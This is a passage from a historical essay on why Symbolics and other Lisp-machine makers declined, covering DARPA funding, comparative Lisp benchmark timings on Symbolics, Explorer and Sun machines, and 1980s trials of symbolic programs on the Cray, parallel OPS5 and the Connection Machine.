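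Roland concludes that DARPA had followed the researchers "blindly down a dead end". Ohlander defended the agency by saying that it bought what people asked for. The Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* is more forgiving, arguing that if DARPA knew that the machines might soon be obsolete, the money was a modest price for starting research early. The machines also stayed in use longer than the word "obsolete" suggests. In about 1989, Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory still had 34 Explorers and two Symbolics machines, alongside three Sun workstations and four NeXT computers. It did much of its routine computing on 80 Apple Macintoshes, 15 of which contained a Texas Instruments board for running Lisp. Funding for all this equipment came mainly from DARPA, the National Institutes of Health and gifts from manufacturers. Because of the gifts, the inventory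 is a poor guide to what the researchers would have chosen at full price.

DARPA's direct purchases were also small compared with the industry. The 99 machines in Roland's list are 1.4% of Newquist's 7,000. Grants certainly paid for many others, but no published record gives their number.

### Federal money and Symbolics' sales

Symbolics' product revenue peaked in fiscal 1986 and fell 45% over the next two years. The table compares that revenue with Roland's figures for Strategic Computing and the National Research Council's totals for all federal AI funding, in millions of dollars.

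| Fiscal year | Strategic Computing | All federal AI funding | Symbolics' product revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 68.2 | 157.1 | |
| 1986 | 104 | 252 | 101.6 |
| 1987 | 102.3 | 257 | 82.1 |
| 1988 | 132 | 274 | 55.6 |

Federal AI funding rose every year while Symbolics' sales fell. The totals are somewhat inflated, because they appear to count everything in Strategic Computing as AI, including work on chips and parallel computers. Excluding that programme, funding still grew from $94.1 million in 1985 to $165 million in 1987, then fell to $159 million in 1988.

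Weinreb nevertheless considers DARPA's cuts very important, because many of Symbolics' main customers ultimately depended on its grants. In 1986, after Congress passed a balanced-budget law, DARPA's computing office lost 31% of its funding between January and July. But funding for the AI part of Strategic Computing only fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, and it recovered to $22.9 million the next year. Funding for the part that developed new kinds of computers fell much further, from nearly $40 million to under $25 million and then to $20.7 million.

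The slowdown in funding growth may have hurt Symbolics more than the cuts. Total federal AI funding grew by 60% in 1986 but by only 2% in 1987. A laboratory that already owns Lisp machines needs more mainly when it hires more people, so its orders can fall sharply when its budget stops growing. DARPA's equipment programme also shrank in 1987 and 1988, but by then its orders had already gone to Sun.

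A later change at DARPA affected symbolic AI more directly. Near the end of the decade, the agency stopped treating machine intelligence as the purpose of its computing research and turned to supercomputers for numerical work such as weather modelling. When the equipment programme resumed in 1989, it mainly bought parallel computers. The change came too late to have caused the fall in Symbolics' sales, but it reduced the agency's interest in the kind of research done on Symbolics machines.

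### Star Wars

Graylin and colleagues describe the government's role differently. They argue that many buyers had money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme, known as Star Wars, and that the fall in sales partly coincided with the programme's end. Their source for the first point was Russell Noftsker, Symbolics' former chief executive.

Weinreb doubts that Noftsker was right, but accepts the argument if DARPA is substituted for Star Wars. The budgets support Weinreb, at least on the timing. Star Wars continued past the late 1980s. Reagan exempted it from the cuts of 1986, and its office went on to contribute $209.2 million to DARPA's work on parallel computers by 1992. Graylin and colleagues also say that DARPA oversaw Star Wars, although Star Wars had its own office. They may have confused it with Strategic Computing, which began in the same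 year and has a name similar to Star Wars' official name, the Strategic Defense Initiative.

Some missile defence contractors may still have bought Lisp machines. Noftsker and Weinreb both spoke from memory, and neither produced a list of customers.

### Why sales collapsed

Weinreb divides Symbolics' customers into those who wrote software on its machines and those who ran programs others had written. The company did well with the first group, mostly universities and research laboratories, but Phillips reports that by 1987 everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. To keep growing, Symbolics needed other companies to sell finished programs that ran on its computers. Only one major seller, ICAD, which made engineering design software, ever committed to the machines.

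Workstations explain much of both groups' buying. The DARPA orders suggest that a Sun ran Lisp well enough for most of the researchers' purposes. Software companies also avoided Lisp machines because their customers wanted to run other programs on the same computer. Unix made this easier, since developers could move a program from one manufacturer's workstation to another's with modest effort, while Symbolics had to write nearly all its own software. In 1988 a Symbolics 3600-series machine cost at least $36,000, and a suitable Sun started at $14,000.

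Disappointment with expert systems is very unlikely to have started the decline, although it probably removed the customers who might have replaced DARPA's researchers. Weinreb recalls that many of Symbolics' sales came from hopes for these programs, and that academics and companies had promised far too much. Phillips adds that some corporate buyers did not know what to do with their machines. But Weinreb dates the backlash to about 1988, when Symbolics' product revenue had already been falling for a year and DARPA's researchers had been ordering Suns for two years.

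The company also made expensive mistakes. In 1984 it began selling its next model before the machine was ready, and customers stopped ordering the current one. In 1986 it signed ten-year leases on offices it soon could not fill. It developed its own monitors, laser printers and networking, and in 1987 its research spending was twice the industry average. When Graylin and colleagues asked the founders what the company's main goal had been, nearly all of them gave different answers. Noftsker and the company's president, Brian Sear, fought over strategy until both had to leave in 1988. Investors cancelled a project with Intel that would have let customers run finished Lisp programs on cheap personal computers.

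Bad management cannot be the main reason, though, because the other three makers left the market too. LMI had different managers and failed six years before Symbolics. Texas Instruments and Xerox were large companies that could afford to lose money on Lisp machines for years, but neither found it worth continuing. All four faced the same competition from workstations. Management does help explain why Symbolics, which still had good software and loyal customers in 1988, failed to become a software company in time. Customers who wanted only its software had to buy the machine too.

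### What happened to the programs

A supplier's failure is weak evidence about whether its customers' methods worked. According to Symbolics' accounts, its revenue from services doubled from $12.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $25.5 million in 1988, while its product revenue fell. Training and consulting produced that growth, so many customers were still paying to use Lisp machines when they no longer wanted to buy more.

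LMI is a clearer case. It had developed PICON, an expert system for controlling industrial processes. In the summer of 1986, as LMI headed for bankruptcy, the PICON group left and founded Gensym to build the same kind of software. LMI was gone within about a year. Gensym went public in 1996, and by 1999 it had more than 250 employees and annual revenue of $35 million. Phillips also reports that by then an ordinary processor, the DEC Alpha, could emulate Symbolics' hardware and run its software about as fast as Symbolics' own chips ever had.

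Budget totals also do not separate symbolic AI from statistical work. The federal category "artificial intelligence" included research on speech recognition, which increasingly used statistical methods. Strategic Computing funded a good deal of this speech research from 1984 on. Total AI funding could therefore rise while the symbolic share fell. Purchase orders have the same limitation, because a laboratory could use a Sun workstation for either kind of program. None of the histories of Symbolics or DARPA cited here describes researchers giving up a symbolic method because they could no longer get a suitable computer.

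### When a specialised computer pays

In a January 1987 article, while Symbolics was still near its peak, Moon predicted that conventional hardware would "always be a couple of years ahead" in speed and price because of its larger market. This was the company's basic commercial problem, since every buyer of an ordinary processor helps pay for designing the next one, and Symbolics had far fewer buyers.

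Moon did not think this was fatal. The processor usually made up less than 25% of a system's cost, and disks, power supplies and sheet metal cost the same in any computer. Moon also expected the software on symbolic machines to stay a couple of years ahead. But if the processor was such a small share of the cost, it could not alone have made Lisp machines three or four times as expensive as workstations. In a machine that cost $80,000 to build, even a free processor would have saved less than $20,000. More likely, the machines were expensive because Symbolics had to recover the cost of designing almost everything from a few thousand sales. It built perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 of the 3600, its most important model, and by 1987 it was already working on its third instruction set. Sun, by contrast, bought its processors from Motorola and based its software on Unix, which other people had largely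 written.

Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, model when it makes sense to buy a specialised chip instead of a general-purpose one. A specialised chip is faster at its task from the start, but its buyers must cover the whole design cost. A general-purpose chip starts out slower but improves every year, and millions of buyers share the cost. The specialised chip makes sense if its speed advantage is large, if it sells in large numbers, or if general-purpose chips are improving slowly.

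A simplified calculation shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose that a specialised chip is $s$ times as fast as a general-purpose one, and that the general-purpose chip improves by a fraction $g$ each year. If the specialised design stays the same, its advantage lasts for

$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. Thompson and Spanuth use an improvement rate of 48% a year for the best period of general-purpose chips and 8% for the years from 2008 to 2013. The table combines the resulting times with their estimates of how many specialised chips a maker would need to sell.

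| Initial advantage | At 48% a year | At 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 years; 1,000,000 chips | 9 years; 81,000 chips |
| 100 times | 12 years; 83,000 chips | 60 years; 15,000 chips |

The sales thresholds assume recent design costs. Chips were much cheaper to design in the 1980s, so the threshold for a Lisp machine was lower, and the figures cannot prove that 7,000 sales were too few. The time limits depend less on design costs. At an improvement rate of 48% a year, a twofold advantage would disappear in less than two years. Symbolics' 3600 series came out about one year late and its next generation about two, so a delay could use up most or all of such an advantage before the first customer received a machine.

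Neural network researchers did not have to pay for designing the GPU, because video game players who wanted better graphics had been buying these specialised chips for years. Symbolics had no comparable customers. Its engineers hoped to sell to other industries, and its machines could run Fortran and C, but few people outside AI had a reason to pay extra for fast Lisp.

General-purpose processors were also improving more slowly. For decades manufacturers had made transistors smaller and run them at higher speeds without using much more power per unit of chip area. This stopped working in the mid-2000s, when higher speeds began to produce too much heat. A researcher who waited two years for a faster CPU in 1987 could expect a program to run about twice as fast. At 8% improvement a year, the same wait made it only about 17% faster. Knight had told Phillips in 1999 that radical changes in chip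 design would come after the incremental improvement of general-purpose chips. This is close to what happened, though Lisp programs were not the ones that benefited.

The type of computation also mattered. Thompson and Spanuth expect specialised chips to help most when a program does many similar calculations at once, reads memory rarely relative to how much it calculates, repeats the same operations in a predictable order, and tolerates rounding. Multiplying large matrices for a neural network meets all of these conditions, while a Lisp program that follows pointers through memory meets almost none, so even a large market would not have given Lisp machines the same gains per chip.

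Once neural networks became a large business, they had enough customers to cover the cost of designing specialised hardware. Google began using its Tensor Processing Unit, a chip designed for neural networks, in 2015, and Nvidia added matrix units to its data-centre GPUs in 2017. Symbolics had hoped that AI customers would cover its design costs in the same way, but neural networks gained most of their customers while running on hardware that another industry had paid for.

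### Institutional hardware today

Leading AI research again depends on computers that no individual could buy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus, the largest system in March 2025, had 200,000 AI chips and hardware costing about $7 billion. DARPA's equipment programme spent a little over $15 million over its whole run, from 1984 to 1992.

Companies have promised to spend even larger sums. In a securities filing, Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune, November 2026). After adjusting for inflation, that is roughly 300 times the cost of Strategic Computing. The company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of sales at that rate.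 It had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing.

The owners of the largest machines have changed since the 1980s. DARPA bought Lisp machines for researchers and lent them indefinitely, and a university laboratory such as KSL could have dozens of the best computers in its field. Pilz and colleagues estimate that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities shrank. Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* attributes nearly 90% of notable AI models released in 2024 to industry, up from 60% the year before. Universities still produced more of the most cited research than companies did, and they can do a lot with smaller models and rented chips, but they cannot train the largest systems themselves.

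A method therefore does not decline just because it depends on costly institutional hardware. Neural networks have come to depend on it more as they have succeeded, because buyers expect larger machines to produce better models and have been willing to pay for them. Buyers of Lisp machines had less reason to keep paying once a workstation could run the same programs well enough. Today's spending could still prove excessive, as Symbolics' ten-year leases did, and a company that had committed too much might fail. If its creditors sold its computers, its models would run just as well on them under new owners.

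## Timings of Lisp on special and ordinary processors

Several people timed the same Lisp programs on Lisp machines and ordinary computers during the 1980s, and by 1988 the ordinary computers were generally faster than Symbolics machines. These timings help show whether the end of the Lisp machine took computing power away from symbolic AI. DARPA's researchers switched their orders to Sun workstations in 1986, which were cheaper, but the purchase records don't show whether they were also slower.

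### Inside the Symbolics 3600

Each word of memory in the 3600 had 36 bits. Two of these helped to store lists. The other 34 held either a 32-bit number with a two-bit tag or a 28-bit pointer with a six-bit tag.

Moon describes how the processor added two numbers. In one cycle of about 200 nanoseconds, one circuit added the values as if they were integers while another checked their type tags and a third decoded the next instruction. If both values were integers, the answer was ready at the end of the cycle. Otherwise the processor discarded the sum and jumped to a slower routine for that kind of number. Engineers call such an instruction generic because it accepts any kind of number.

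Programmers could not switch the checks off. Moon's reasons were that ambitious programs are never finished enough to remove the checks safely, and that a program should stop with a clear error rather than give a wrong answer. The extra bits added about 10% to the cost of memory.

The 3600 could also store a list without most of its pointers. The fact (LOAN SMITH 12000) normally needed six words, two for each cell. In compact form it needed three consecutive words, and the two spare bits in each recorded whether the list continued in the next word or ended there. This halved the space but saved little time. According to Gabriel's *Performance and Evaluation of Lisp Systems* (1985), moving to the rest of a list took five cycles in compact form and six in ordinary form. Adding an item to the front of a compact list required an ordinary cell, so many lists ended up partly compact and partly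 linked.

Because every word carried a tag, the hardware could also distinguish addresses from numbers and do part of the garbage collector's work. The collector ran in small steps alongside the program and concentrated on recently created objects, which programs tend to discard soonest. Users therefore rarely had to wait through long pauses like those on McCarthy's IBM 704.

### Moon's comparison at equal cycle times

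To find out how much the design itself contributed, Moon compared three processors that each took about 200 nanoseconds per basic operation: Symbolics' 3640, DEC's VAX 11/780 minicomputer, and Motorola's 68020, the chip in Sun's workstations, with its timings recalculated for a slower 10 MHz clock.

The Lisp test was Boyer, a small theorem prover by Robert Boyer and J Moore. It uses about a hundred rules, such as one that replaces "x is greater than y" with "y is less than x", to rewrite a logical statement until only nested if-expressions remain. It then checks that the result is true in every case. In one run, Gabriel counted about 790,000 reads of the first half of a list cell, 460,000 reads of the second half and 226,000 new cells. Boyer does almost no arithmetic, so it is a fair sample of the list processing that engineers designed Lisp machines to do.

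The 3640 ran Boyer 1.75 times as fast as the VAX running the Portable Standard Lisp dialect. On a numerical Fortran test, the VAX was 1.8 times as fast as the 3640. Each machine was therefore faster at the work it was designed for, by a similar margin. The 3640 also ran Boyer 2.1 times as fast as the 68020, and it did all its checks while the other two machines ran with theirs turned off.

The choice of software mattered even more than the choice of processor. With DEC's Common Lisp, the same VAX was 3.9 times slower than the 3640, so changing the Lisp system on one computer changed its speed by a factor of 2.2. During Gabriel's four-year study, some Lisp systems likewise became two or three times faster overall as their developers tuned them after seeing how they compared with the others.

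Moon warned against taking the numbers very seriously, and pointed out that assuming equal cycle times favored Symbolics because faster conventional chips were available. The 68020 in the Sun 3/260 ran at 25 MHz, not 10 MHz. If speed rises in proportion to clock rate, Moon's ratio implies that it would have run Boyer about 1.2 times as fast as the 3640. The ratios also leave out garbage collection, which took the VAX another 20 seconds in Gabriel's timings of Boyer. Including it might well have widened Symbolics' lead over the VAX.

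### The GigaMos table

GigaMos Systems, a competitor that had taken over the remains of LMI, was designing its own Lisp processor, the K. Its *Gabriel Benchmarks*, a confidential table dated 23 December 1987, compares the machines as customers could buy them, using about twenty of Gabriel's test programs. The table below gives the times for six of these programs in seconds. The Explorer II was Texas Instruments' newer Lisp machine.

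| Test | Main work | Symbolics 3600 | Explorer II | Sun 3/260 | Sun 4/260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tak | Function calls, small integers | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Boyer | Rewriting lists | 11.99 | 6.03 | 6.58 | 3.40 |
| Traverse | Following links between records | 49.95 | 35.02 | 25.24 | 6.51 |
| Puzzle | Search using arrays | 13.89 | 5.77 | 4.30 | 1.70 |
| Triangle | Search using arrays | 151.70 | 80.99 | 71.83 | 28.14 |
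| FFT | Floating-point arithmetic | 4.75 | – | 69.46 | – |

The Sun 3 beat the basic 3600 on 19 of the 20 tests for which the table has times for both. The Sun 4, which used Sun's new SPARC processor, was 3.5 to 15 times as fast as the 3600 on the tests for which GigaMos had a Sun 4 figure. It was almost eight times as fast even on Traverse, which mostly follows pointers.

FFT is an odd exception. It computes a Fourier transform, a standard numerical calculation, in a style that Gabriel compares to Fortran, and its arithmetic resembles a neural network's more than a theorem prover's. Yet a Lisp machine ran it nearly 15 times as fast as a Sun. The 3600 kept a floating-point number inside a tagged word, whereas many Lisps on ordinary computers put each new result in a separate block of memory and kept its address. That was a weakness of the software more than of ordinary processors. In Gabriel's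 tests, a PDP-10 running MacLisp, a dialect from the early 1970s, needed only 4.00 seconds for FFT because its compiler kept intermediate results on a stack reserved for numbers.

### How far to trust the table

GigaMos had a commercial reason to make the 3600 look slow, but its times for the 3600 on Boyer, FFT, Puzzle and Triangle match those in Gabriel's 1985 book to the hundredth of a second. GigaMos evidently copied them, so the table compares 1987 Suns with an older machine running older software. With an optional unit that fetched instructions early, the 3600 ran Boyer in 9.40 seconds, still much slower than both Suns.

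A more serious problem is that the Sun programs were fully declared. The programmer had told the compiler the type of each value, so the compiler could leave out most of the checking. GigaMos itself noted this and expected the Suns to take several times as long as the Explorer II under equal conditions.

The effect of leaving out type checks depends on the test. Tak does little except call functions and handle small integers, and Steenkiste and Hennessy found that unchecked arithmetic made it 6.3 times as fast on MIPS-X. Multiplying the Sun 4's time by 6.3 gives 0.50 seconds, only slightly better than the 3600's 0.60, so declarations could account for nearly all of the Sun 4's advantage on Tak. Boyer does almost no arithmetic, so they don't explain the Sun 4's advantage there. Checking every list operation added about 15% on average to the running time of Steenkiste and Hennessy's programs.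 Even if checking had doubled the Sun 4's time on Boyer, it would have taken 6.8 seconds, against 12 on the 3600.

Small tests also favoured ordinary computers with good caches, because a small program can fit in a cache that a large one would overflow. Gabriel warned that this makes the results of such tests optimistic. When the cache on Stanford's PDP-10 was off, a version of Tak took about nine times as long. The 3600 had a fast store for the stack, the area where a program keeps the working data of its current functions, but no general data cache.

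Gabriel's figures also show that Lisp machines were never far ahead of all other computers. The same PDP-10 ran Boyer in 6.47 seconds of processor time, about half what the 3600 needed. But garbage collection took another 11.6 seconds, and the user, who shared the machine with others, waited 23.5 seconds in all.

### Two larger programs

Richard Acuff of KSL tested two programs that the laboratory used every day, each with roughly ten thousand lines of code. SOAR solves problems by searching and can store what it learns as new rules. BB1 lets parts of a program cooperate by posting partial results to a shared store. Acuff (1990), in *Performance of Two Common Lisp Programs on Several Systems*, timed 22 Lisp systems between late 1987 and early 1989. Each machine ran with its usual windows and background tasks, and without expert tuning. These are some of the results, in seconds:

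| Computer | SOAR | BB1 | Compiling SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics 3645 | 193 | 111 | 252 |
| Explorer II | 94 | 27 | 132 |
| Explorer II Plus | 62 | 17 | 78 |
| Sun 3/260 | 154 | 62 | 687 |
| Sun 4/260 | 58 | 56 | 307 |
| Sun 4/280 | 82 | 34 | 523 |
| Compaq 386 | 126 | 47 | 386 |

All the Suns in the table and a Compaq personal computer ran both programs faster than the Symbolics machine. Neither program had been rewritten to suit the Suns, so these timings are better evidence than the GigaMos table.

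Acuff also ran BB1 with the compiler set to favour safety over speed. This added 11% to the usual time on the Sun 3/260 and 41% on the Sun 4/280, far less than the multiples GigaMos expected. But GigaMos was partly right about the Explorer II. The Sun 3 took 2.3 times as long as the Explorer II on BB1, though the two machines had taken almost the same time on Boyer.

Ordinary processors had overtaken Symbolics machines by 1988, but Texas Instruments' special Lisp processors could still compete. The Explorer II Plus ran BB1 twice as fast as the best Sun and came within a few seconds of the fastest time on SOAR.

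The rankings were not very stable. The Sun 4/260 ran SOAR faster than the Sun 4/280 but ran BB1 more slowly. Acuff could not explain the BB1 result, or why the Symbolics machines were slower than expected. Both programs fitted in memory, so the tests are little evidence of how the machines would handle larger programs that had to keep fetching data from disk.

### Why ordinary processors coped

Part of the explanation is in what Lisp programs do. The designers of MIPS-X had relied mainly on measurements of programs in Pascal and C, two conventional languages. Steenkiste and Hennessy ran eleven Lisp programs on the processor and found them less unusual than their reputation suggested.

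Loads and stores, which move data between the processor and memory, made up about 41% of the instructions the Lisp programs executed, compared with 37% for a group of C programs and 30% for a group of Pascal programs. Only 20% of the Lisp programs' memory accesses went to the heap, which holds lists and other long-lived data, while 55% went to the stack and 25% to global variables and constants. About one instruction in twelve therefore accessed the heap, and not all of those followed a pointer from one cell to another.

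This qualifies the picture of Lisp as mostly pointer chasing, but following pointers can still slow a program down. The top of the stack is nearly always in the cache, while a list cell may not be. If one heap access in ten goes to main memory, a wait of three cycles, about what Patterson's figures imply for 1982, adds 0.02 cycles to the average instruction. A wait of 80 cycles, the figure for 2001, adds about two-thirds of a cycle. The one-in-ten rate is invented, and it would be lower for a program that keeps using the same few lists.

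Nearly half of the arithmetic and logical instructions shifted or selected bits, almost always to handle tags. Multiplication and division made up about 1% of arithmetic and logical instructions, or 0.4% of all instructions. Even in a program that manipulated algebraic fractions, they made up under 8% of arithmetic and logical instructions. The thousands of extra multipliers that speed up a neural network would therefore barely speed up these Lisp programs.

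In 1987 Steenkiste and Hennessy compared ways of implementing tags with and without special hardware. They found that a minimal amount of hardware gave most of the benefit, and that tags could add fairly little overhead even with none. Sun's SPARC was a general-purpose processor, but it had a little of this support, with add and subtract instructions that checked two tag bits.

Software can also avoid much of the work of handling tags. If a program stores each integer as eight times its value plus a fixed tag, adding two such words gives eight times the sum plus two tags. Subtracting one tag leaves the correctly tagged sum. The program doesn't have to remove the tags before adding and restore them afterward, though it still has to check them.

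Current systems also have a software remedy for floating-point numbers. The standard 64-bit format has many bit patterns that mean "not a number", and some JavaScript systems use the spare ones to hold integers and addresses. An ordinary floating-point number then fits in one word, as on the 3600, and needs no separate block of memory. Watt calculates that this cuts the space for such a number from 24 bytes to 8. In Watt's tests on six fairly recent computers, adding integers stored directly in words was 1.4 to 7 times as fast as adding integers stored as separate objects. The advantage was much smaller than for checking tags alone, because the programs also did other work.

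### What users lost

These timings weaken the claim that symbolic AI declined because it lost its special hardware, since Lisp programmers stopped needing that hardware for speed at about the time they lost it. A laboratory that replaced a Symbolics 3600 with a Sun 4 could run Boyer about three and a half times as fast. Compared with the slightly later Symbolics 3645, the Sun 4 ran SOAR three times as fast and BB1 twice as fast.

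Defenders of Lisp machines reply that the main attraction was the software, not speed. On a Symbolics machine a programmer could change one function while the rest of the program went on running. After an error, the debugger could still show every argument and local variable. The operating system was written in Lisp, and programmers could use parts of it in their own programs. Moon objected that the usual comparisons all left out this software, because it would not run on conventional computers.

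Acuff wrote that once a machine is fast enough, compatibility, cost and the programming environment almost always matter more than speed. A better environment could even lead to faster programs, because the programmer would have more time to improve them. Compile time was one measurable part of the environment. The Symbolics machine compiled SOAR in about four minutes and the Sun 3 in more than 11. Compiling SOAR from scratch and running the tests took six minutes on the Sun 4/260, over seven on the Symbolics and 14 on the Sun 3, although the Sun 3 ran the tests themselves faster than the Symbolics.

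Tim Bradshaw, a long-time Lisp programmer, argues in the 2025 essay *The lost cause of the Lisp machines* that the machines' programming environments did not depend on special hardware. Bradshaw grants that the environments were very good but says developers could build equally good ones for ordinary computers. Amoroso (2025), a member of the Medley Interlisp project, recommended the essay to the project's developers in a message of the same title. Medley Interlisp supports Bradshaw's argument because it keeps the environment of Xerox's Lisp machines running on present-day computers.

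Moon's 1987 argument can be reconciled with Bradshaw's. Moon wrote that such software either could not run on conventional processors or "would require much faster hardware". Hardware that fast arrived in the 1990s, with the DEC Alpha. People who moved to a Sun in 1988 did not yet have it, so for some years they probably gave up a better programming environment. That may have made symbolic programs slower and more expensive to develop, but researchers still had the computing power to run them.

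## Trials of parallel machines on symbolic programs, 1980–1995

Workstations made up for the speed that Lisp programmers lost along with their specialized machines. But some researchers wanted programs to run hundreds or thousands of times faster, which no single processor of the 1980s could manage, so they tried supercomputers and machines with many processors. Their results are the earliest evidence on whether symbolic programs can use the kind of hardware that later helped neural networks.

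### Lisp on a Cray

Cray supercomputers got much of their speed from vector registers. Each of the eight registers held 64 numbers, and a single instruction could add or multiply two registers number by number. Between 1982 and 1984, a group from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Utah moved Portable Standard Lisp, a dialect designed to run on many kinds of computer, to these machines. According to *The Implementation and Optimization of Portable Standard LISP for the Cray* (Anderson, Kessler and Galway, 1987), the attraction was the chance to solve symbolic problems too large for other computers, and perhaps to combine symbolic methods with big numerical programs.

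The compiler first translated Lisp into a set of about 50 instructions for an imaginary Lisp computer, then replaced each with Cray instructions. The intermediate instructions moved single values, added them or called functions. The group found none that corresponded to a vector operation, so it left the vector registers unused.

Slow memory was another difficulty, because Lisp programs spend most of their time accessing memory. Reading a word from the Cray's memory took about 14 times as long as reading a register, compared with about four times on more conventional computers. The group reduced the delay by keeping the current function's working data and the most heavily used global variables in a bank of 64 spare registers, which made programs about 25% faster.

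The table gives some of the results in seconds, all with the same Lisp dialect.

| Test | VAX 11/780 | IBM 3081 mainframe | Cray | Cray's gain over the VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyer (theorem prover) | 41.3 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 17 times |
| Browse (pattern matching) | 50.3 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 8 times |
| Puzzle (search using arrays) | 16.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 20 times |
| Triangle (search using arrays) | 212.2 | 25.4 | 12.7 | 17 times |

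(The original tables are labelled in milliseconds, which must be a mistake. In 41.3 milliseconds a VAX could complete about 200,000 basic operations, and Boyer reads list cells more than 1.2 million times.)

The Cray-1's clock was 16 times as fast as the VAX's, so its 17-fold gain on Boyer was about what an ordinary processor with that clock would have achieved. The IBM mainframe, which was built for business computing, was at least half as fast as the Cray on every test in the table and nearly as fast on Browse. By the end of 1987, a Sun 4/260 workstation could run Boyer in 3.40 seconds, according to the GigaMos table. The Cray, which cost millions of dollars, was perhaps one and a half times as fast as the Sun, though this comparison is rough because the Lisp systems differed and the Cray's time may include garbage collection that the Sun's leaves out.

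The trial shows that existing Lisp programs gained nothing from vector hardware. It is much weaker evidence about what a redesigned program could have done, since a compiler that first translates everything for an ordinary computer is unlikely to produce vector instructions. Anderson and colleagues had identified a possible use for the vector registers in garbage collection, but had not yet tried it when they published. The collector scans the stack and the symbol table from beginning to end, and loading them 64 words at a time would have reduced the time for each access from 14 cycles to 2.

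### Matching rules in parallel

Expert systems looked like better candidates because each rule could apparently run on its own processor, so that all the rules in a 600-rule program could be compared with the facts at once. But the best method on a single processor already avoided most of those comparisons.

This was the Rete algorithm, which Charles Forgy of Carnegie Mellon had invented for rule-based programs. It uses the fact that only a few facts change on each pass. The program converts the if-sides of its rules into a network of tests and keeps the partial results, so that it never repeats a test on an old fact. Take the second loan rule, which calls an applicant's position shaky if the applicant has held the job for under two years and has missed a payment:

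1. The fact "Smith has held the job for one year" arrives. It passes the test "under two years", and the program adds Smith to list A.
2. The fact "Smith has missed two payments" arrives and passes the test "at least one missed payment". The program adds Smith to list B, looks for Smith in list A, and finds a match. Rule 2 is now ready to run for Smith.
3. The fact "Jones has missed one payment" arrives. The program adds Jones to list B, finds no Jones in list A, and stops. It does not look at Smith again.

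If another rule also tests for missed payments, the program performs the test once for both. Rete therefore makes a rule-based program much faster on one processor, but leaves less work to divide among many.

Gupta, Forgy and colleagues concluded in *Parallel Algorithms and Architectures for Rule-Based Systems* (1986) that parallel matching would speed up rule-based programs less than tenfold. Each changed fact affects only a few rules, and some of those rules need far more work than others, so most processors finish early and wait. The program also changes only a few facts before all the processors have to stop while it chooses the next rule.

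Most work of this kind relied on simulations. In *Parallel Implementation of OPS5 on the Encore Multiprocessor*, Gupta, Tambe and colleagues (1988) ran OPS5, a widely used language for writing rules, on a real computer with 16 processors and a shared memory. They treated each comparison of a new item with a stored list as a separate task and put the tasks in a queue for any free processor to take. A typical task lasted only 100 to 700 instructions, so processors could easily spend more time waiting for access to the queue than doing the work. Giving each processor its own queue helped two of the three test programs a great deal. The table shows how much faster matching became with 13 processes than with one.

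| Program | Rules | One queue | Several queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik, which solves Rubik's cube | 70 | 6.3 times | 11.4 times |
| Weaver, which plans the wiring of chips | 637 | 3.9 times | 8.2 times |
| Tourney, which schedules tournament matches | 17 | 2.6 times at best | 2.4 times |

The largest speedup for any program in the study was 12.4-fold. These figures cover only matching, which took about 90% of the running time. By Amdahl's law, matching 12.4 times as fast would make the whole program 5.8 times as fast, though the group recovered some of the difference by starting to match before the previous rule had finished running.

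Tourney did badly partly because of how its author had written it. A few rules had conditions with no variable in common, like a loan rule that pairs every applicant with every branch of the bank. The processors then had to take turns using the same part of memory. When the group used its knowledge of tournaments to rewrite two of these rules, the gain rose from 2.7 to 5.1.

The limits on speeding up Weaver with parallel processing were harder to remove. In one of its shorter cycles, which had about 100 tasks, only six or seven could run at once on average, so nearly all the processors in a 1,000-processor computer would have been idle. Longer cycles had more tasks that could run at once but tended to end in a chain of comparisons, each of which needed the previous one's result.

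The same group got a larger improvement without parallel hardware. The standard version of OPS5 ran in Lisp and interpreted the network step by step. Gupta and colleagues wrote a new version in C that compiled the network into machine code, and on a single MicroVAX II it was 12 to 25 times as fast. Weaver's running time fell from 1,104 seconds to 86. The group warned that other researchers had been comparing carefully tuned parallel programs with the slow Lisp version, which made parallelism look far more effective than it was.

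### The Connection Machine

Danny Hillis, a graduate student at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, proposed a computer with a million tiny processors. In *The Connection Machine*, Hillis (1981) complained that symbolic programs became slower as they became smarter. With a few hundred facts, they already took minutes to make decisions that should take seconds, and Hillis wanted them to use a few million.

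The machine was designed for semantic networks, which store knowledge as links between concepts. One link might record that Clyde is an elephant and another that elephants are grey. To find Clyde's colour, a program follows links upwards from Clyde until it reaches a concept with a recorded colour. To find everything that is grey, an ordinary computer may have to search the whole network, one pointer at a time.

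Hillis gave every concept and every link its own processor, with about 150 bits of memory. The processor for "grey" could send a message to "elephant", which would forward it to every kind of elephant, and all of these would forward it at the same time. If each concept had ten others below it, a message would reach a million concepts in six rounds. Each round took several steps because a processor could have only three connections, so a concept with 1,000 links would have needed a tree of 999 processors, ten levels deep. But the time depended on the depth of the network and hardly at all on its size. Like any computer that follows pointers, the machine still had to wait at every link, but it could follow a great many links during each wait.

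In 1983 Hillis co-founded Thinking Machines Corporation to build the Connection Machine, and DARPA gave the company a $4.5 million contract. Hillis wrote that the machine was not meant to be a general-purpose parallel computer, and the first model, the CM-1, was not one. *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Taubes 1995) reports that the CM-1 cost $5 million, about as much as 54 Symbolics machines at DARPA's discount, and that few AI laboratories could afford one. The company sold seven, mostly with DARPA subsidies. Scientists in other fields had little use for the CM-1 because it could not run Fortran and had no hardware for floating-point arithmetic.

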